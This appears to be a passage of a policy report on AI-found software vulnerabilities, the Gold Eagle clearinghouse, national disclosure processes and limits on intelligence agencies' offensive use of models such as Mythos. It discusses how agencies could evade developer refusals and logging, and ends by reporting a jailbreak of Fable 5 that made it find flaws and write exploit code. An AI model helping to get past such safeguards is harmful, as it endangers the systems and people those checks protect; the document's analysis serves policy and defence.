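In August CISA and the Treasury launched the software that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. A report that meets CISA's conditions for coordinated disclosure then becomes a case in VINCE, the platform where finders, coordinators and vendors discuss a flaw, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Gold Eagle is for AI-enabled reporting in bulk. A tester with one traditional finding should still use VINCE directly, the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

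It is less clear who sees a report besides CISA, CERT/CC and the vendor. In July a senior White House official said that administrators were still working out how to share flaws with participants without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Mayer Brown noted that the government hadn't said how long participants would keep findings to themselves, or whether a software company could warn its own customers in the meantime. A company should get an answer about customer warnings before it submits anything, because its contracts may require them.

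Software and people both help rank the flaws. A spokesman for Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would use automation and AI to "analyze and prioritize reports" for CERT/CC. The White House official described a team of government and industry engineers who sort and fix flaws. In late July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) found no published guidance on how the team would decide which flaws come first.

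Taking part in Gold Eagle is voluntary. The initiative coordinates repairs but mostly doesn't order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). But CISA can issue binding directives requiring federal civilian agencies to patch specific flaws.

SC Media expected Anthropic to take part, and the White House official said participants would use Mythos in the search. The launch announcement names no foreign partner. An allied agency can send a flaw to CERT/CC like any outsider, but no published rule lets it see what Gold Eagle holds. If American participants find the docbadge flaw first, the French tax authority may learn of it only when the maintainers publish the fix. Allies also have reason to be cautious because the NSA takes part in the clearinghouse, and a signals intelligence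 agency may have its own uses for an unfixed flaw.

### The law that protects companies that share

Companies hesitate to report an unfixed flaw because a customer or regulator could later use the report against them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces that risk. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the law gives companies some protection from lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory action when they share information about threats and defences. The White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without this law.

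The law was due to expire on 30 September. Congress has temporarily extended it to 11 December, while banks, utilities and other industries are asking for an extension to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). In October, Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will not accept a long renewal without a provision on speech.

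Renewing the law might not be enough. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, said there was little detail about what protection a company gets when it voluntarily reports a flaw. He wants Congress to amend the law. *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026), from FDD, a Washington research institute, likewise calls for explicit legal protection for sharing information about AI-related flaws. Until Congress acts, a cautious company will probably report flaws to the vendor but not to the government.

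### Criticism of Gold Eagle in August

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive asked security experts whether Gold Eagle would help. Alex Stamos, security chief at the firm Corridor, saw "no need for the government to step in here". Others thought it could be moderately useful if it stuck to a few tasks.

They doubted the scheme could prevent duplicate searches. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, pointed out that researchers outside the scheme will keep searching whatever they like. She thought the government could more realistically stop its own agencies from scanning the same code twice. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, considered the concern about false reports "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had become much better at sorting Mythos's findings. He saw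 more value in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it.

The government has an advantage in prioritising repairs because it knows which industries foreign attackers are targeting, but it can't set one order of repair for everyone. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris argues that at least two of the four criteria in CISA's patching directive depend on the organisation applying them. A hospital, a bank and a federal agency may all run docbadge and still be right to patch it at different times. Gold Eagle could supply the facts that apply to all of them, such as whether attackers are using a flaw, and let each organisation decide its own order of repair.

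Moussouris also warned that CERT/CC has too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Of all the criticisms, this one has received the weakest answer. The Software Engineering Institute points to automation, which can remove duplicates and sort reports, but a person still has to find the three docbadge volunteers, persuade them that the flaw is real and agree on a date.

Critics also objected to putting the Treasury in charge. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which partly explains why the Treasury was chosen, but the department has no history of working with researchers and maintainers. Stamos would rather restaff CISA, which Congress had already given the job. CISA replied in its August fact sheet that it was helping to run the clearinghouse, and it described Gold Eagle as an addition to private efforts. At least three of those efforts are new: the Linux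 Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell. Lorenc expected the coordinators to need a flowchart showing whom to tell and in what order.

The most serious objection is that a thief who stole a single database of unfixed flaws could attack thousands of systems without having to search any of them. Moussouris noted that CISA had recently left keys to its own cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months. FDD recommends strict access controls and constant monitoring. Gold Eagle could also delete the exploit once it has passed a flaw to the vendor, keeping only a short description for spotting duplicates.

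### Gold Eagle in December

CISA scheduled a new reporting platform, VINCE-NT, for 17 September and announced that it would accept reports only there after 17 November. People who find flaws can still contact CERT/CC through the old portal, but they have to use VINCE-NT if they want CISA to act.

CISA is also losing Lindsey Cerkovnik, an experienced manager who helped oversee its tracking of software flaws and planned to start a new job in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). That month, hackers broke into the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, and the bureau took systems offline (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*). Nothing public connects the breach to Gold Eagle's data, but it won't reassure companies deciding whether to trust a clearinghouse that the Treasury leads.

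Moussouris had urged the government to record repair rates and times before Gold Eagle began, so that officials could later show whether it had helped. The government doesn't appear to have published such figures.

### Two legal duties to report

In the EU and China, vendors have to report some flaws to the state. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers companies that sell hardware or software in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Each notification goes through a shared platform to a national response team and ENISA. The national team normally passes it to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available, but may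 delay this on security grounds.

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. Vendors must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The rules also forbid people to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In 2021 Alibaba Cloud staff found a severe flaw in the logging software Log4j and told its maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company that December because it hadn't promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

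Under the EU's reporting threshold, the state learns of flaws that some attackers already know, while under China's it learns of flaws that perhaps only the finder and the vendor know, usually before a patch exists. Cary and Del Rosso concluded in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, that reports made under China's rule can reach the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service.

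The table applies both duties to findings that a partnership might produce.

| Finding | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 rules |
|---|---|---|
| The agency has found a flaw but told nobody | No duty | No duty on a foreign agency |
| The docbadge volunteers know of the flaw, and nobody is exploiting it | No duty, though anyone may report voluntarily | No duty on volunteers outside China |
| A company in China learns that its product contains the docbadge flaw | No duty until attackers exploit it | Report within two days |
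| Attackers exploit a flaw in a router on sale in the EU | The manufacturer must warn within 24 hours of learning of it | A vendor in China must report within two days |
| The tax authority finds a flaw in a portal it built for itself | No duty, because it doesn't sell the portal | No vendor's duty |

The attacks on RouterOS began at least nine days before the EU reporting duty took effect. If the duty had applied by then, MikroTik, a Latvian company, would have had to report the two exploited flaws once it learned of the attacks, but not the other four.

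Both laws place their duties on vendors, so neither forces a cyber agency in Europe or America to reveal what it has found. But if the agency reports a flaw to a vendor with operations in China, Chinese rules may require that vendor to tell the Chinese state within two days. The vendor needs the details to write a patch, so withholding them wouldn't help, but the agency can prepare a workaround for its own country's operators before it sends the report.

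### The backlog

By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic. FDD notes that they did so within the programme's first month. About half that many CVEs, of all severities, are published worldwide in a typical month. Partners can fix flaws in their own products without reporting them, so many of these flaws may never become public.

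Reports to open-source projects are easier to track. In July, Moussouris wrote that maintainers had patched 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid flaws listed on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, or about 6%. She also complained that Anthropic wasn't keeping the dashboard up to date, so the true share was probably higher.

The security firm Trail of Bits runs a similar dashboard for Patch the Planet, its effort to repair open-source software. In August it listed 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of them, or 23%, and another 213 had a proposed fix waiting for approval. The remaining 1,357 had no merged or proposed fix, though maintainers had examined and closed some of those reports.

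These totals mix very different problems. Many entries describe a malformed message that stops a recording in Scapy, a tool for building and inspecting network traffic. These are real bugs, but much less serious than a flaw that lets an attacker take over a router. The severity ratings are also inconsistent. For one car-diagnostics protocol, Trail of Bits rates a fault that lets a one-byte message halt a recording as high severity, and a very similar fault as medium.

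An example shows what an agency could do about a backlog. Suppose its model finds 60 real flaws a week, 12 of them dangerous. The agency's four staff work a total of 120 hours a week, and each flaw takes one person four hours to reproduce and report, so they report 30. Maintainers fix 15 a week, a quarter of what the model finds, which is close to the Patch the Planet share. If nobody ranks the flaws, staff and maintainers take them in random order.

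When the staff rank the flaws, they first spend 15 minutes on each of the 60 and then report only the 15 that look worst, including 9 of the dangerous ones. This leaves them 45 hours. In the last row, they use that time to report five more flaws and write a patch for each of those five, at five hours per patch. Of the 20 flaws they report, 11 are dangerous.

| Arrangement | Fixed per week | Unfixed after 26 weeks | Of these, waiting with maintainers | Of these, dangerous |
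|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four staff, no ranking | 15 | 1,170 | 390 | 234 |
| Eight staff, no ranking | 15 | 1,170 | 1,170 | 234 |
| Four staff, ranking | 15 | 1,170 | 0 | 78 |
| Four staff, ranking and writing patches | 20 | 1,040 | 0 | 26 |

Doubling the staff doesn't increase the number of flaws fixed. It moves 780 flaws from the agency's private list to the maintainers' inboxes, where more people can see them. More staff would help if the maintainers picked out the dangerous flaws themselves, but the docbadge volunteers don't have time to do that. Ranking the flaws removes two-thirds of the dangerous backlog without any additional fixes. On these numbers, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, was right to call for "ruthless prioritization" in August.

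Only the patches increase the number of repairs, and by how much depends on whether maintainers have time to review them. The agency also ends up with more than 1,000 flaws that it has judged minor and told nobody about. That list would be valuable to a thief, and some of the flaws may be dangerous when combined. The agency could release the least sensitive ones as ordinary bug reports, with no deadline, and search less new code until it has dealt with the rest.

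### How allies share warnings

Allies can start by exchanging lists of the software they are searching. If the French and Dutch agencies both plan to examine docbadge, one can choose another library, and neither has to reveal a flaw. The lists are still sensitive because they show which software each country depends on.

When an agency shares a flaw, it usually marks how far the recipient may pass it on. Many agencies use the Traffic Light Protocol, in which red limits a warning to the named recipients, amber to organisations that need it and their clients, and green to the wider security community, while clear allows publication. An amber warning about docbadge would let an ally alert its hospitals but not post the details online. The labels have no legal force of their own, so agencies rely on recipients to follow them.

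Governments also cooperate in public. In July, agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Japan published CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), joint guidance for organisations that receive reports. Moussouris criticised it for leaving out the international standard on how organisations should handle reports internally. That is a serious gap when most of the delay comes after the report. The Five Eyes countries had issued a joint statement in June. Public documents like these can encourage common practices, but they can't include the details of an unfixed flaw.

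Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, The Next Web reported. The United States did not sign. Allies still need their own agreement on reporting flaws, because the promise would presumably cover a model that attacks outsiders during a test but probably not an unexploited flaw in docbadge.

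That agreement should state what the recipient may do with a warning. An allied agency that sits inside an intelligence service could use the docbadge flaw against a foreign ministry before the maintainers release a fix, and the ministry might then discover the flaw and use it against others. The sender can ask the recipient to promise to use the warning only for defence, but can do little to check that it does. The sender can limit the damage by sending the workaround early and the exploit only after the fix is released.

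## Limiting offensive use by the agencies that get access

A developer that gives an intelligence service a vulnerability-finding model has to trust the service not to exploit hundreds of flaws, rather than the single flaw an ally might warn it about. The service also keeps its work secret.

### Where defence and attack diverge

To confirm the docbadge flaw, the tester finds the missing length check, crashes the program and writes an exploit that takes over her test machine. An attacker would take the same steps, which is why such work is called dual use. It serves defence if she then sends the exploit to the maintainers, and attack if she sends it to a colleague who breaks into foreign networks.

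AI has made the shared part of the work much cheaper. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that a sophisticated exploit can take people days or weeks to write. Anthropic's own security team reported that Mythos Preview attacked a complex Linux target from start to finish in under a day for less than $2,000 (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*).

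Once attackers have an exploit, they still have to make it work on machines they can't inspect, get it to the target without setting off alarms, and leave themselves a way back in. Defenders rarely need to do any of this unless they are staging an authorised attack. A developer can therefore forbid the use of its model for these steps without hampering much defensive work, but an experienced intelligence agency can do them with its own tools.

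### Three test cases

An agency that searches its own government's code for flaws can also use what it finds to attack others. Suppose the tax authority asks the agency to examine its portal, and the search turns up the docbadge flaw. If the agency repairs the authority's copy and tells nobody else, it has protected its own government and gained a way into every other organisation that runs docbadge. *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) reports that the NSA tested Mythos on Microsoft software in the spring, which may have put it in a similar position. The NSA almost certainly runs Microsoft products and has good reason to check them, but many of the governments it spies on run them too.

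An agency's purpose is harder to judge when it searches for vulnerabilities in a foreign product that its own ministries use. CERT Polska's search of RouterOS, a Latvian product, led to patches. A signals intelligence agency could run the same search, give the same reason, and keep the results to itself. The two searches would look the same, so a developer that wants to know an agency's purpose must ask what happened to the findings.

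Suppose the agency wants to confirm a flaw in a word processor used almost only by the ministries of a hostile state. The agency has almost nobody at home to protect from that flaw. It could still have a defensive reason, for instance if a domestic company has an office in that country and has to use the program, but it should write that reason down before it starts.

OpenAI allows approved users to test only systems they own or have permission to test. This rule does not exclude this last case, because the agency would install the word processor on its own machine. Anthropic requires independent research to end in coordinated disclosure, which in practice would prevent the agency from using the flaw for spying, because it would have to report the flaw to the hostile state's supplier, who could then fix it. A duty to disclose therefore separates defence from attack much better than a rule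 about whose machine the agency uses.

### Anthropic engineers at the NSA

Axios revealed in April that the NSA had Mythos Preview, but its sources did not say how the agency was using it. Other organisations with the model were mostly searching their own systems. In the first week of June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations.

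The newspaper's unnamed sources, who were familiar with the arrangement, expected the model to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* points out that they did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations or only adapting the model and showing staff how to use it. The newspaper's report is therefore evidence that the NSA wanted Mythos for attack as well as defence, but it does not establish that the model has helped anyone break into a foreign network.

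According to Paganini, the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not answer TechCrunch's request for comment. He also writes that the arrangement rests on an explicit exception to the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, but gives no source.

A person close to Anthropic defended the arrangement to the Financial Times, arguing that "the best way to build a good defence is to build a good attack" and that adversaries will build AI attackers anyway. That is a good reason to attack practice networks, as the participants in Crossed Swords did, but a much weaker reason to attack Iranian ones. Paganini objects that the argument doesn't explain why Anthropic would give a spy agency, without confirmed oversight, a model it considers too dangerous for an ordinary security researcher.

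In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic drew lines against mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. The report does not show Anthropic crossing either line, since breaking into a foreign government's network is neither of these. But if the report is right, Anthropic has given different customers very different terms, since ENISA got Mythos 5 for defensive use only. Another signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, joined Glasswing in June, according to Paganini, but nobody has published its terms.

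### How the United States decides whether to disclose a flaw

Governments have procedures for deciding which flaws to keep secret. The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the default unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

Suppose an NSA analyst finds the docbadge flaw. The NSA submits it to the process's secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other members, who then have five business days to agree or object. If anyone objects, specialists from the agencies concerned spend up to seven business days looking for a compromise.

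Cases they can't settle go to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly. Ten departments and agencies sit on it, including the CIA and the departments of Defense, State, Commerce and Homeland Security. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. An agency that disagrees with the result can take the case to the National Security Council.

Board members consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much harm it could do. They weigh these against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. They also consider what would happen to American companies, and to relations with other countries, if people learned that the government had kept the flaw secret. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government should tell the vendor within seven business days where possible. If it keeps the flaw secret,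 it must reconsider that decision every year.

The public learns very little about the results. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were cases from earlier years. The yearly review therefore releases some of the flaws the government had kept, but outsiders can't tell whether 10 is a large share of them. The office also didn't know how many of the 39 had been patched.

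Congress's intelligence committees get a fuller, classified report that includes the number of flaws agencies submitted for review and the number they left out. Loopholes allow the government to keep some flaws out of the review, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

### How the United Kingdom decides

Britain gives its defenders more say, although they work inside the intelligence agency. In 2018 GCHQ and its defensive arm, the NCSC, described the procedure in *GCHQ and the NCSC publish the UK Equities Process* and acknowledged that they do not disclose every flaw they find. The Equities Technical Panel, made up of specialists from the intelligence agencies and the NCSC, examines each flaw first. Harder cases go to the GCHQ Equity Board, which is usually chaired by someone from the NCSC and can include other departments.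 The NCSC's chief executive chairs the Equities Oversight Committee, which checks that the procedure is working and advises the chief executive on cases the board refers upward.

The criteria resemble the American ones. According to Tech Monitor, officials ask whether a fix is feasible, what intelligence the flaw could provide, how much GCHQ depends on it, and how likely others are to find and exploit it. They also ask whether users could protect themselves without a patch, for example by changing a setting. They review every decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

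SecurityWeek compared the NCSC chief's power to make the final decision with giving the FBI the key role in the United States. But the chief executive at the time was also a director of GCHQ. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a technology industry group, similarly objected in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that nearly all the decision-makers came from the intelligence community. It asked for seats for industry and non-governmental organisations.

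The NCSC's technical director, Ian Levy, argued that moving the defenders out of GCHQ would make things worse, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*. He said other agencies would still look for flaws, and the NCSC would be less likely to see what they found or influence what they did with it. This is a serious argument for keeping the NCSC inside GCHQ. It is a weaker reason to give all of GCHQ one account with an AI developer, since the NCSC could have its own account and still keep its seat on every panel.

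### Whether these processes can handle thousands of flaws

Both governments designed their procedures for flaws that skilled people found one at a time. Six weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic was reporting more than 23,000 flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects (Cimpanu, 2026, *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*). Paganini calls these potential flaws and says Anthropic considered 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Anthropic's findings don't normally enter the American process, but a government agency's findings would if it ran the same model on the same code.

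The table gives a rough estimate of the work this would create if each of the ten members spent an hour on every flaw and members disagreed about 5% of the flaws.

| New flaws submitted per year | Hours of review per member per week | Disputed flaws per monthly board meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | Fewer than 1 |
| 2,000 | 38 | 8 |
| 6,202 | 119 | 26 |

At 2,000 flaws a year, each member would need about one full-time reviewer, and at 6,202 about three. A large government can afford that, but would have more trouble finding enough people who have security clearances and know the software. An hour is also a short time to work out who depends on docbadge. The board would have to settle 26 disputes in a meeting, spending perhaps ten minutes on each.

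The government could reduce the review work by disclosing every flaw automatically unless a member objected within five days and gave a reason. If flaws instead waited in a queue until someone had time to review them, they would pile up in an intelligence agency's files. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises an article arguing that tension between offensive and defensive interests is growing as both the United States and China gain AI that finds flaws.

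A yearly review is also too slow. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so other people may be able to find a secret flaw well before its first review. If five rivals searched the same code with different models, and each independently had the 16% chance of finding a given flaw that Echo's comparison suggests, at least one would find it about 58% of the time. The true figure could be much higher or lower, but officials should now give more weight to the chance that someone else will find a flaw. A review every three months would suit that risk better.

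Governments also have to consider the theft of exploits. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the WannaCrypt attack used exploits stolen from the NSA, Tech Monitor reported.

### Flaws found under defensive terms

No published part of the American process requires an agency to disclose a flaw because the agency found it with a company's model. The flaw goes through the same review as any other, and the government may keep it secret. Canada's framework likewise covers flaws that the country's signals intelligence agency, CSE, discovers through operational research or obtains otherwise. A developer that wants disclosure therefore has to require it in the contract.

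The American rules allow for such a clause, because under them agreements with private companies can limit what the government does with a flaw. Officials probably had in mind secrecy agreements, in which a supplier forbids the government to disclose a flaw, but a contract could also forbid the government to keep one secret. An intelligence agency that accepted Anthropic's terms for independent research and then kept a flaw secret would be breaking those terms, even if the review board had approved the secrecy.

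The clause should cover the flaw itself, not only the session in which the model found it. Otherwise an analyst could tell a colleague where to look, and the colleague could find the flaw again by hand and claim that the contract didn't apply. Enforcing the clause would be even harder, because the developer would first have to learn that the agency had kept a flaw. If an American company then sued, the government could refuse to produce evidence by claiming it was a state secret.

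### What each limit can detect

A developer can limit an agency's use of a model in several ways. The table shows what each could prevent and what it would reveal about an agency determined to hide its work.

| Limit | What it can prevent | What it can reveal inside a secret agency |
|---|---|---|
| Use policy | Open or careless misuse | Nothing, unless an employee reports a breach |
| Model refusals | Requests that are plainly attacks, such as one naming a foreign ministry's live server | The refused request, if the developer receives the logs |
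| Logging | Little directly, though it may deter misuse | Patterns of use, such as repeated searches of software that nobody at home runs |
| Separate access for the defensive unit | Direct use by the agency's attack teams | Logins from outside the unit, but not findings that staff pass on |
| Outside audit | Keeping flaws without a recorded reason | Secret flaws, if the auditors can see every file |
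| Revocation | Further use of the model | Nothing, and the agency keeps any exploits it has made |

Model refusals are less effective at limiting a cyber agency than an ordinary customer. The agency uses a cyber-permissive model because it needs to write exploits, and it can run the work on a copy of the target in its own laboratory, where the request looks like any other test. Logs would reveal more, but if the model runs on an isolated network, the developer sees only what the agency chooses to send. According to Tom's Hardware, the engineers at the NSA were also customising Mythos for "specialized applications". A developer's staff working inside an agency can notice misuse, but they may be unable to tell their employer what they saw.

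Separate access for defensive staff is easy to set up and worth having. The NCSC, for example, could hold an account that only its staff could open, with separate logs and a separate spending limit. Staff could still pass a finding to colleagues who work on offensive operations, so the agency would also need a rule that findings from that account go to the affected software's vendor.

Only an auditor with a legal right to see secret files can check whether staff obey such a rule. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees GCHQ's decisions about software flaws. According to IPCO's *The Equities Process*, this oversight began at the request of GCHQ's director, and regulations gave it a legal basis in December 2022. Few other countries have publicly disclosed a comparable arrangement.

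The commissioner's office has limited money for the job. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the equities process among duties the office took on without extra funding, and gives the office's budget for 2025–26 as £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before. The office also oversees about 600 public authorities. According to the report, the foreign secretary refused in 2023 to give the commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The commissioner challenged the refusal and got the documents in September 2024. Even an auditor with legal powers may therefore have to wait months for evidence.

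An auditor could start by comparing the number of serious flaws the agency confirmed, taken from the model's logs, with the number it reported to vendors, taken from its correspondence. If the agency confirmed 300 and reported 280, the auditor would ask to see the files on the other 20. Counting minor flaws would be less useful, because even an honest agency may have a backlog of hundreds it hasn't had time to report.

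Revoking access is the developer's strongest threat, but it comes late and matters less as other models improve. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* notes that a researcher has already used the open-weight model Kimi K3 to find new flaws. An agency that lost access to Mythos could switch to such a model and lose only a few months of progress. The developer would no longer be helping the agency attack anyone, but it would also lose its only chance to see what the agency was doing.

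### Unauthorised access to restricted models

These limits apply to people the developer has approved, but Curry reports that at least one unauthorised group has had access to Mythos. The group would have been able to use the model without stealing a copy of it. An intruder in a cyber agency's account would be in an even better position, because the agency's version refuses fewer requests and the developer expects the account to be used to produce exploits.

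Goldman Sachs bankers with ties to Hong Kong also lost access to Mythos, because of concern that the Chinese government might get hold of it. Curry does not report that they had done anything wrong. The case shows that access can end for some of a customer's staff while the rest keep working. An agency should ask for this option in its own agreement, so that it doesn't lose the model everywhere if one office comes under suspicion.

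### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The dispute over who sets the limits began in January, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating a $200 million contract. The Pentagon demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon moved to cut the company off, and in early March the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. According to Tom's Hardware, the label put an American company in the same category as the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE.

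The government's position is that elected officials and the law decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier with a veto would have power over military operations that voters never gave it. Some defence officials told Axios that Anthropic's position proved the military couldn't rely on the company when it needed to, which Anthropic denies.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that in a narrow set of cases AI can undermine democratic values instead of defending them. Anthropic also has a practical reason to set its own limits, because outsiders can't check how a secret agency interprets "lawful". But the same secrecy makes those limits hard to enforce, so the company's position would be stronger if it could say how it checks compliance.

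The Pentagon turned to OpenAI, which added safety clauses to its deal after a public backlash. The Pentagon accepted them, so Tom's Hardware suspects that the quarrel with Anthropic was partly political. That may be right, but OpenAI's clauses may also have left the government more freedom to interpret them.

Courts have reached different conclusions about two versions of the designation, which were made under different laws. A federal court in California put one on hold in the spring and ruled in August that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The other went to a federal appeals court. At a hearing in May, one of the judges said she had seen no evidence that Anthropic had acted in bad faith, Paganini reports. The court nevertheless upheld that version on 25 September by two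 votes to one.

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Neither decision settles whether a developer may restrict what a government does with its model. But the appeals ruling makes restrictions riskier for American companies, because refusals, monitoring and revocation all require the company to keep some influence over the model.

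A cyber agency's lawyers should look closely at the phrase "all lawful purposes" in a contract. American law allows the NSA to break into foreign networks for intelligence, so the phrase would permit offensive use without mentioning it. A foreign agency will have more trouble getting such terms because it can't threaten an American developer with a designation in the United States.

### The December reports on the NSA and cryptography

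In December the question became whether an intelligence agency should also limit what developers do. OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Neither company has named the affected algorithms. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models found flaws in internet cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed*, the companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and don't affect the new American standards for quantum-resistant encryption.

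Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are working out with it what to disclose and when. They are keeping their methods secret and adding safeguards so that their models won't help people attack widely used cryptography. These weaknesses are much harder to handle than the flaw in docbadge because no single vendor can fix them. Every organisation that uses the affected cryptography has to replace it, and the two companies expect their own replacement to take until the first half of 2027.

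The next day, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government had been discussing the problem with the companies since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The government asked them to pause, partly because it feared China would steal the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei, who does not name his sources, also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the government has rejected or pulled back several.

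Reuters reported the same day that the NSA was considering formal rules. Researchers might need government security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography, and commercial users of AI might find it harder to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The NSA might also get a first look at any significant code-breaking findings, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

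On 8 December the NSA responded that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". In a statement to Lotz (2026), published in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, it said it was working with AI companies to protect their models, research and people from foreign spies, and "simultaneously advancing research that improves national security". DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The NSA's statement doesn't rule out a pause in that field.

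The NSA has acted as a defender in at least one important respect. On 2 December it publicly told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. An agency that wanted only to exploit the new weaknesses would have had good reason to stay silent. But seeing a weakness first would give the NSA time to use it before anyone else could guard against it. Under the 2017 equities rules, flaws in NSA-approved cryptography already go to the NSA first, and the agency is responsible for submitting them for review.

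The NSA is also taking on more roles. It uses Mythos, runs the secretariat that handles disclosure decisions and has a key part in the government's voluntary programme for testing new models. In August its deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Allied agencies have a direct interest in what it does with that access. If the rules Reuters described took effect, ANSSI might no longer be able to use an American model to check the encryption in French government products, while the NSA could learn of weaknesses in that encryption before France did.

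## When the developer's own government cuts off access

The US government has already stopped allied agencies from using an American model. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from every foreign national, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans. Two weeks later, more than 100 approved American organisations got permission to use Mythos 5 again, while ENISA had to wait until September.

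### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they used it to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported the administration's account, which was that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

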